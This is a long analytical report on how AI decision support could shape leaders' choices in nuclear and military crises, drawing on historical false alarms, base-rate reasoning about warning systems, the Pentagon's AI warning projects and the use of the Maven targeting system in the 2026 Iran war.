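# AI advice to leaders in fast-moving international and military crises

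## Crisis decisions made in minutes or hours, and what AI advisers would do

Political and military leaders in an international crisis rely on other people to tell them what is happening, what is likely to happen next and what they could do about it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to take over parts of that work, and how much it can help depends on how long the leader has. Leaders have the least time when they are warned of a nuclear attack. A long-range missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Within that time, sensors must detect the launch, officers must judge whether it is real, and someone must reach the president. Some analysts estimate that the president, who alone can order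 a nuclear launch, would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Ronald Reagan gave a lower figure in his memoirs, "Six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope", which Knight-Boyle (2025) quotes in *All the King's Weapons*, her account of the American launch system.

The time pressure comes from an option called launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors such as satellites and radar indicate an attack but before any warhead lands.

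Experts disagree about how binding the ten minutes are. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue, in a passage that Knight-Boyle cites, that American policy pushes the president towards launching under attack. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos and that the president can always wait. They think the pressure to fire the silo-based missiles would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They do worry about an attack on the leadership, because a president who expects to be dead or cut off within minutes has a reason to hurry even if the submarines survive. If they are right, the ten minutes limit the option of firing the silo-based missiles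 more than they limit the decision as a whole.

The same argument applies to crisis stability, the degree to which neither side gains, or believes it gains, by striking first. A government that keeps all its missiles in known silos and expects to lose them has a much stronger motive to fire early than one with submarines at sea.

Most crises unfold more slowly. Chambers and colleagues separate "highly constrained" windows of minutes from "constrained" ones of hours or a few days, and a major cyberattack usually belongs with the second kind. Malicious code can shut down a power grid in seconds, but no missile is in flight, so the time a leader has depends on how fast the damage spreads and how long it takes to identify the attacker. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy had thirteen days, from 16 October 1962, when he learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, to 28 October, when Nikita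 Khrushchev announced their withdrawal. Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike but had settled on a naval blockade by the time he spoke to the public on 22 October. If he had had only ten minutes to decide, he might well have ordered the air strike.

### From the sensor to the leader

American infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass it to command centres in Colorado, in Omaha and at the Pentagon, where early-warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. The Colorado team has three minutes to make that judgement, according to a radio report carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017). As a safeguard, the military wants confirmation from a second kind of sensor that relies on different physics, in practice a ground radar. Knight-Boyle writes that the radars pick up a long-range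 missile roughly ten minutes after launch, so a president under severe time pressure might act before any radar data arrives.

Officers meanwhile add increasingly senior people to a conference call, up to the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and, if the warning holds up, the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would then brief the president on the options, most of which planners have prepared years ahead and keep in a "black book" near the president. Once the president chooses, the Pentagon can send the order in about a minute. Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive it, and nobody can recall them after launch.

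When there is more time, the process becomes a loop. Chambers and colleagues describe advisers going back and forth between working out the situation and working out courses of action (the military term for options, each with its steps and expected effects), because a better understanding of the situation changes which options make sense.

AI could be used at almost every step before the president decides. Software could sort real missile tracks from glitches, combine the tracks with intelligence reports, draft the briefing, estimate the adversary's next move or assemble options. Chambers and colleagues noted in 2019 that in the most urgent cases the president would be briefed by voice or video call, with nothing as good as the computer models that officials consult during a hurricane. The Air Force was then leading work on a decision-support tool to fill that gap, though Chambers and colleagues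 do not describe it as AI.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article that draws on government documents and contracts, describes a growing role for AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a nuclear launch and stop it beforehand. An AI prediction at that stage is harder to check than a missile warning because there is no rocket plume to look for yet.

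For now, the military is adopting AI slowly in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that this use is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon has concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. The Maven Smart System, its software for combining battlefield data, is one of these conventional uses. But assessments of nuclear threats draw on ordinary intelligence reports as well as missile sensors, so a mistake that a chatbot introduces into one of those reports could reach the president even if nobody has installed AI in the nuclear system.

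Something close to this apparently happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an Indian Express article relaying a CNN investigation, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information about a Chinese ship, including details from its manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo as parts of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI write this up as an intelligence report, which circulated in the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

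The story rests on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon did not respond, and CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted. Still, Biddle (2026) makes the fair point in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the model went wrong under direct human supervision. People caught the error late, by going back to the evidence, and they had time to do so.

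If the boarding had gone ahead, an operation peripheral to the war with Iran would have turned into a confrontation with China. That would have been escalation, which is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not.

### Assessing, forecasting and proposing

The ship example also illustrates the difference between three jobs that people tend to lump together as "AI advice". Situation assessment means judging what is happening now, who is doing it and why, which here meant working out what was in the hold and who had sent it. Forecasting would have meant estimating what China would do if American troops came aboard. Option generation would have meant listing alternatives to boarding, such as shadowing the ship, asking Beijing about it or waiting for it to reach a port.

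Advisers can fail at each of these jobs in a different way. An assessment usually concerns a fact that somebody could in principle check before acting, as officials eventually did. Nobody can check a forecast until the events have played out, and perhaps not even then if the leader acts to prevent the outcome. A list of options is neither true nor false, and its worst defect may be a missing option. The jobs also depend on one another. Because there were no nuclear components, even an accurate forecast of China's reaction to their seizure would have been useless.

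In all of these cases, the software is an AI decision support system, which assesses a situation, forecasts or recommends while a person makes the decision. The chatbot classified the cargo, for example, and commanders decided whether to board. Human advisers have the same role. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley told Congress when he chaired the Joint Chiefs that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the "chain of command". In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, a step that Scharre and Depp welcome. That commitment does not address what a machine may tell the person deciding.

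Advice can settle much of a decision before a leader makes it. Knight-Boyle gives the example of Harry Truman, who read a memorandum on the atomic bomb by General Leslie Groves in April 1945, two weeks into his presidency. Groves took for granted that the United States would use the bomb, and wrote that the target had always been Japan. Some historians conclude that Truman never made a true decision about Hiroshima, because he inherited the premises behind it. Truman had more than three months to question the memorandum, and a president with only ten minutes would have far less chance to notice the assumptions behind an AI system's advice.

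### What people hope for and what they fear

The strongest hope for AI advisers is that they could help leaders sort through information in a crisis. A crisis produces more radar tracks, intercepted messages and rumours than any staff can review, so leaders have to act on a fraction of them. In the *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the Texas National Security Review, scholars who are pessimistic on the whole allow that AI could help leaders pick out the important information, misperceive less and choose responses better suited to de-escalation. They also expect space-based surveillance to give staffs more time to understand what is happening.

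It is less certain that leaders would get to keep that time. If software reads the evidence in one minute instead of five, the leader can spend the other four thinking, or the military can use them to respond sooner. *Nukes and AI*, ChinaTalk's interview with former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses whether better data and decision support lower nuclear risk or make escalation faster and more opaque. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 that AI may also let adversaries speed up their targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

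Any adviser, human or AI, can do only a limited amount about time pressure. Chambers and colleagues list four remedies: gain more time to gather information and deliberate, use the available time better, reduce the need to decide quickly, or give up the prompt options altogether. AI advice could plausibly help with the first two. The third depends mostly on things like submarines and secure communications, and the fourth is a political choice that Chambers and colleagues advise against.

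A leader might trust the software without good reason, deliberate less and act before anyone can check its advice. The roundtable's *Introduction* notes that AI aids sometimes produce "hallucinations", which are confident but baseless statements, and may be unable to explain how they reached a conclusion. Developers also have very few real nuclear crises to train them on. The *Introduction* adds that people tend to distrust new technology too much at some times and trust it too much at others, so leaders could make either mistake.

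Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a duty officer might report an attack because the software flagged one, although the radar shows nothing. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's correct advice, as when a president dismisses a real warning because the last one was false. Either error can be disastrous. Chambers and colleagues likewise count two kinds of miscalculation: striking on false or incomplete information, and failing to strike in time when a strike would have helped.

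McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, offers psychological support for the fear that hurried leaders will check advice less. People under time pressure fall back on quick, intuitive judgement, and overconfident people neglect the base rate (how often a given kind of event happens in general). Weather forecasters predict rain well because they soon learn whether they were right, but leaders in a nuclear confrontation have almost no past cases to learn from. Her evidence comes from general research on judgement, not from leaders using AI, so it does not establish that a leader with AI would check less than one with a human staff.

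### The evidence there is

As of early October 2026, there is no public record of a leader deciding a nuclear crisis on AI advice. The Chinese ship is the closest known case, and published accounts of it mention no decision by the president. Governments keep such things secret, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The evidence available so far is indirect.

Past false alarms, such as the Soviet one of 1983, show how real officers acted under time pressure with faulty machines, though the cases are few and the machines were far simpler than today's. Militaries have recently used AI in war, but this provides more evidence about finding targets than about advising heads of government, and much of it remains classified. Forecasting records let researchers score software against actual outcomes, mostly on questions less unusual than a nuclear crisis. In experiments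 on people, researchers can measure the effect of advice because they control who receives it, but participants don't face the stakes of a real crisis. Researchers can rerun simulations with language models hundreds of times and learn a lot about the models, but perhaps not much about presidents. Theorists can work out what follows when two rivals both rely on such systems, provided their assumptions hold. Technical tests can establish that an attacker is able to fool a system, but not how often one would succeed in the field. Cyber cases involve real disputes over who attacked whom, and in some of them investigators later found out whether the first answer was right.

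## What nuclear false alarms show about automated warning

Missile-warning officers have worked with computers since the 1960s, and several times their screens have shown a nuclear attack that was not happening. Four of these false alarms are known well enough to reconstruct. Officials wrote secret papers about the two American ones within days or months. Accounts of the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 rely far more on memoirs and interviews, so their details are less trustworthy.

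The American conference calls had three levels in those years, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation requested by the Senate Armed Services Committee. When a sensor picked up something doubtful, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference". If the head of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs missile warning, thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people. A "missile attack conference", which nobody had ever convened as of October 1980, would have added the president.

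### Test data on a live display, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, with nothing to indicate that the alarm was false. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it had all the features of an attempt to destroy command centres, bombers and silos at once.

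The missiles came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its new computers. Somehow the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and people still repeat that version. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which presents declassified documents on these alarms, calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

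Officers found the error by comparing the display with the sensor data. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this to President Jimmy Carter in a top-secret memorandum included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. Sensor data reached Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon directly as well as through NORAD, so officers there noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from the moment the test data appeared.

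Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also raised their alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had received orders to raise their alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable. He had a motive to reassure Carter, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the false alarm, to a president who could check his claims.

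Whether a present-day AI system would have caught the error depends less on the quality of the model than on which data engineers connected it to. A system reading the raw satellite and radar data would very likely have caught it, and faster than the officers did. But NORAD's processed feed showed a complete, realistic attack, and a system reading that feed would probably have reported the attack with confidence.

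Brown also told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had "eliminated" the chance of a repeat, but the error recurred twice in two days four months later, according to memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980 the computer of a new radar took a simulated target for a real one. The next day an operator in Australia, acting on a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as real. A general was supervising on both days, and crews recognised both errors at once. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was told there was no money. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

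### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines anyway, because bombers have only minutes to escape. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

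NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so "000" might go out as "002" or "200". NORAD's staff couldn't see the errors because they had no display of what they were sending.

Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why the crews disbelieved the screens within minutes: the sensors had detected nothing, the reported launches followed no sensible sequence, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The error was cruder than the test data of the previous November. Even so, the forces kept responding after the alarm was over. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to close the matter formally, and this routinely required the Pacific Command's airborne command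 post to prepare for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

The false warning recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. GAO reports that this led to another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says the response stayed below that level.

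The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary. He wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation. The aide called back with 2,200, then called again, a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems to fit better, since that alarm began in the early hours of the morning in Washington and 2,200, unlike 250, is the sort of number that a chip writing 2s would produce. The story is second-hand, but it is a rare account of an adviser using most of his few minutes to wait for better evidence.

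Investigators disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right if the first is about firing weapons and the second is about moving forces. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, adds that the officers were lucky, because they might have gone further if a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with the faulty data.

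The fault could be caught with simpler measures than AI. NORAD added a program that compared each outgoing message with what had gone into it, changed the format of the line check and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. A language model asked to summarise three screens that disagreed might have made things worse by producing one coherent story, which would have hidden the disagreement that made the officers suspicious.

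### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellite system. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

In its account of the "autumn equinox" incident, PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Soviet satellites looked across the edge of the Earth at a shallow angle, so that a rising rocket would stand out against black space. American satellites, by contrast, looked down on the Earth. Around the equinox, the sun, a Soviet satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that sunlight glinting off high clouds resembled rocket plumes.

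Petrov had much less to go on than the Americans had in 1979 and 1980. Soviet ground radars could not have detected a missile from the United States for many minutes, so the lack of a radar detection was almost no evidence at first. He reported a false alarm within about five minutes, and the radars later confirmed that nothing was coming. In interviews years later, he said that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles and that he did not trust such a new system. He also put his confidence at the time at roughly fifty-fifty. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. Popular accounts that credit him alone with preventing a war therefore go beyond the evidence.

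AI would probably have repeated this error. A classifier trained on the system's early data would have had few examples of that alignment of sun and cloud, and such programs can assign high confidence to wrong answers when inputs differ from their training data. It would do better after training on some years of such glints. A language model could also make the argument about the five missiles, but the Petrov story appears so often in the text developers train these models on that replaying the incident would be a poor test of an AI adviser.

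An assistant that countered Petrov's doubts would be more worrying. It could have suggested that five missiles might be aimed at the leadership, or pointed out that the warning carried the top reliability rating. Petrov was at fifty-fifty, so he would not have needed much persuading. Researchers have begun to study this kind of influence by giving people advice during a simulated launch warning.

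### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a fast, multi-stage rocket climbing off the Norwegian coast, much as a missile from an American submarine would. Even a single missile could have been part of an attack, because one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind Russia's radars ahead of a larger strike.

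The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase through which he could authorise a nuclear launch. This was the first known time that anyone had activated such a briefcase in a real alert. Within several minutes the track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down in the sea near Svalbard. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

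It is uncertain how close Yeltsin came to a decision. He said publicly the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but he was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to look vigilant. Some specialists think later accounts exaggerate the danger.

The radar had worked correctly, but its crew had not received the letter announcing the launch. Software that matched every new track against a list of announced launches would have given them that information in seconds. Of the false alarms, this is the one where an AI system would most plausibly have helped, although a clerk forwarding the letter would have helped just as much.

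### RYAN and Able Archer 83

The Soviet leadership had meanwhile built a slower warning system. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, started a programme called RYAN, a Russian abbreviation for nuclear missile attack, to look for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. Officers abroad watched for things such as blood drives and lights burning late in ministries. Some later recalled sending alarming reports they didn't believe because Moscow had asked for them.

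The programme also drew on a computer model that combined tens of thousands of weighted items on military, economic and political strength to score Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet leaders reportedly felt safe at about 60 percent, and by 1984 the score had fallen to around 45. But the score measured relative strength. A weak Soviet Union was in danger of attack only if the Americans wanted to attack it, and the model had no good way to estimate whether they did.

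In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the move to nuclear war. Soviet air units in Eastern Europe stopped routine flying. According to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, wrote that his side could always find an explanation for why the Soviets weren't flying. On 9 November, a week after the routine flights stopped, overhead photographs showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at a base in East Germany. Perroots advised against raising the American alert in response, and the exercise ended without incident.

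Historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack in 1983. History News Network, reporting on documents that Nate Jones collected at the National Security Archive, describes Soviet leaders as expecting a first strike and preparing to pre-empt it. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that those leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. But a presidential advisory board wrote in a top-secret 1990 report, released in 2015, that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" (quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). The Soviet files that could settle the question remain largely closed.

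A modern AI system could follow far more indicators than RYAN did. It would still have no past first strikes to learn from, and if leaders told it to look for preparations for an attack, it would find things that fit. More processing power would not have corrected that mistake in RYAN and might have given its results more authority.

### How much one alarm should change a leader's mind

When the officers of 1979 and 1980 doubted their screens, they were implicitly weighing the alarm against the base rate of real attacks. The calculation is short. Let *p* be the chance of an attack today before any alarm, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

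*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over a million days, there would be one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm signals a real attack is therefore about 0.1%. Someone who mistakes the 99% detection rate for the chance of an attack overestimates that chance about a thousandfold.

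Now suppose a severe crisis in which the chance of attack on a given day is one in a thousand. A million such days would contain 1,000 attacks, 990 of them detected, and 999 false alarms, so the same alarm from the same system would have about a 50% chance of being real. The difference comes from the assumed chance of attack, which nobody can measure because it is a leader's guess about an enemy's intentions. RYAN raised that guess in the same years that Petrov's satellites produced their false alarm.

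A second sensor changes the result a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The table gives the chance of a real attack, assuming both sensors have the error rates above.

| Evidence | Quiet day (one in a million) | Crisis (one in a thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alarms, no second sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| One alarms, the other stays silent | 0.001% | 1% |
| Both alarm, errors fully independent | 50% | 99.9% |
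| Both alarm, a tenth of each one's false alarms come from a shared fault | 1% | 91% |
| Both alarm, all errors shared | 0.1% | 50% |

The second row describes what happened in 1979 and 1980, when a display showed an alarming attack but satellites and radars detected nothing. Even in a crisis, the lack of detections cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 1%. But it is evidence against an attack only once the second sensor could have seen the missiles, which is why Petrov's radars helped him so little.

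Even a small shared source of error removes most of this gain. Two independent sensors would both give a false alarm on about one day in a million. If a single fault in common software causes just a tenth of each sensor's false alarms, both will be wrong on about one day in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Two alarms on a quiet day then mean a 1% chance of attack instead of 50%. In November 1979 three command posts saw the same apparent attack, which could have passed for confirmation, but all three pictures came from one contaminated source at NORAD. The direct feeds from the sensors, which were independent of that source, exposed the error.

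The actual alarm rate depends on what counts as an alarm. Hart and Goldwater report that officers held 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, about one every four days, to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. They also held 3,703 routine conferences over the same 18 months. Only four events reached a threat assessment conference before the repeat of 6 June, about one every 137 days. At that rate, and with a prior of one in a million, about one in 7,400 such conferences would be a response to a real attack.

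Some of those warnings involved real missiles. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski about a Soviet test launch in March 1980 whose possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. By the late 1980s, the warning centre was observing up to 600 launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. A flawless launch detector would have reported every one of them, and somebody would still have had to determine that none was an attack.

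People handled all these warnings without disaster, but that record is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems. A crew that got only half of its serious false alarms right would still get four in a row right one time in sixteen. The 147 evaluations of possible threats are stronger evidence, since even a 2% error rate would produce a run that long without a mistake only about one time in twenty, but most of those cases were presumably easier. There is also a selection effect, because if officers had misjudged a warning badly enough, there might be nobody left to record it.

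The archives also have gaps. Pentagon reviewers blacked out most of Brown's memorandum to Carter on the alarms of May and June 1980. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of its 1985 testimony, notes that false events had continued, but few details about them are public.

A false alarm can also make it harder to respond to a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed stray data.

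### AI in missile warning today

The Japan Times (2018) carried a Reuters report on secret Pentagon programmes that used AI to predict missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea. Some of the Pentagon's work on AI for missile warning has since become public. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, uses as its main example software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

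Agahi describes two further uses for AI: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, and looking for odd sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. American satellites were already matching signatures against known Soviet missiles in 1980. The difficulty then was making the system sensitive enough to miss nothing without flooding crews with false alarms. Better pattern recognition could ease that problem by lowering *f* without lowering *d* in the calculation above. If the false-alarm rate fell from one day in a thousand to one in ten thousand, an alarm on a quiet day would still mean only a 1% chance of attack, but in a crisis it would mean 91%. The remaining false alarms would therefore be harder to dismiss.

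The second idea could help with failures like the faulty chip in 1980, if the software monitors the communication lines as well as the sensors. Neither idea addresses the question Agahi considers hardest for AI, which is whether a correctly detected launch is a threat.

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a more ambitious system, a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. New data should reach the screen within five seconds, and preferably two. Alerts should carry confidence scores and support analysts, people supervising from outside the loop, or fully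 automated workflows. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the software must also attribute threats, even when the data are degraded, and that companies will demonstrate it in an unclassified test environment.

This is still a request for proposals, with no published results, and neither outlet describes it as a tool for nuclear launch decisions. Saving a few seconds would have made little difference in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers needed minutes to compare the display with separate sources. A system that merges those sources first could make the comparison for them and flag any conflict. But it could also hide the conflict by averaging the sources into a middling confidence score, and a bug in the merging software would affect the satellite and radar evidence together.

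A score of 90% might mean that the object is very probably a missile, or that the country is very probably under attack, and the table shows how far apart those two probabilities can be. If the software combines intelligence reports with sensor data, it may also raise its score because relations with the other country are tense. An officer who then makes a separate allowance for the tension counts the same evidence twice, and can correct for that only if the display shows the sensor readings separately from the intelligence.

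## What wartime use of AI shows about speed and error

The American military already uses software called the Maven Smart System to merge many sources into one picture, but for finding and striking targets rather than warning of missiles. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. Maven's heaviest known use has been in the war that the United States and Israel started against Iran on 28 February 2026. That war offers the best evidence so far of what a large organisation does when AI saves it time, although presidents don't use Maven to pick targets.

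### How Maven works

Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2024, Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using it to draw on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts are supposed to check the labels. When the user selects a target on a map, Maven ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

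Before Project Maven, people did this work with eight or nine separate systems, copying information from one to the next. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says collecting the data took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysing it.

Users can put questions to Maven in ordinary English through a language model, which so far has been Anthropic's Claude. It is less clear how much else the model does. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, has said that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action, which is close to the advice a leader would want in a crisis. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited role, scanning and summarising documents, and writes that language models are not yet capable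 of making targeting decisions.

Maven's users include the Joint Staff in Washington, the regional commands and NATO allies. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 a year later, based solely on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

### How much faster?

Officials have made broad claims about speed and given few details. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said that AI tools can turn processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, but DefenseScoop notes that he did not say which tools he meant. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how much of the pace came from software and how much from having a lot of aircraft and missiles. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports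 that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment for Al-Monitor's (2026) report on Maven's performance in the war.

Unnamed sources have given journalists more specific claims. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff in earlier wars needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal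 review. This is probably the most reliable of the speed claims, because it covers a defined task and comes from people who were investigating a failure.

Palantir has an obvious interest in making larger claims. Al-Monitor reports that a speaker at one of the company's events said a system that cuts the whole sequence from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

The best-known figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also credits the corps with cutting the time needed by a factor of 100. That may be a saving in staff misreported as a saving in time, since 2,000 divided by 20 is 100.

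None of these claims comes with an error rate. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it infers this from the software's design and doesn't count mistakes before and after Maven was introduced.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The evidence that they were American is strong. Munitions experts matched the fragments to Tomahawks, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate, according to Just Security. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the US military's own first assessments, finished within a week, also indicated that the United States was responsible. In September UN investigators found reasonable grounds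 to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Donald Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July he conceded that an American mistake was possible but suggested that images of the missile fragments might be AI-generated.

There is no serious doubt that the attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children, but the exact figures are unsettled. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Associated Press found in July that there was still no complete list of the dead and that the number of missiles was unknown. Bloomberg reports two missiles, and Just Security describes three strikes.

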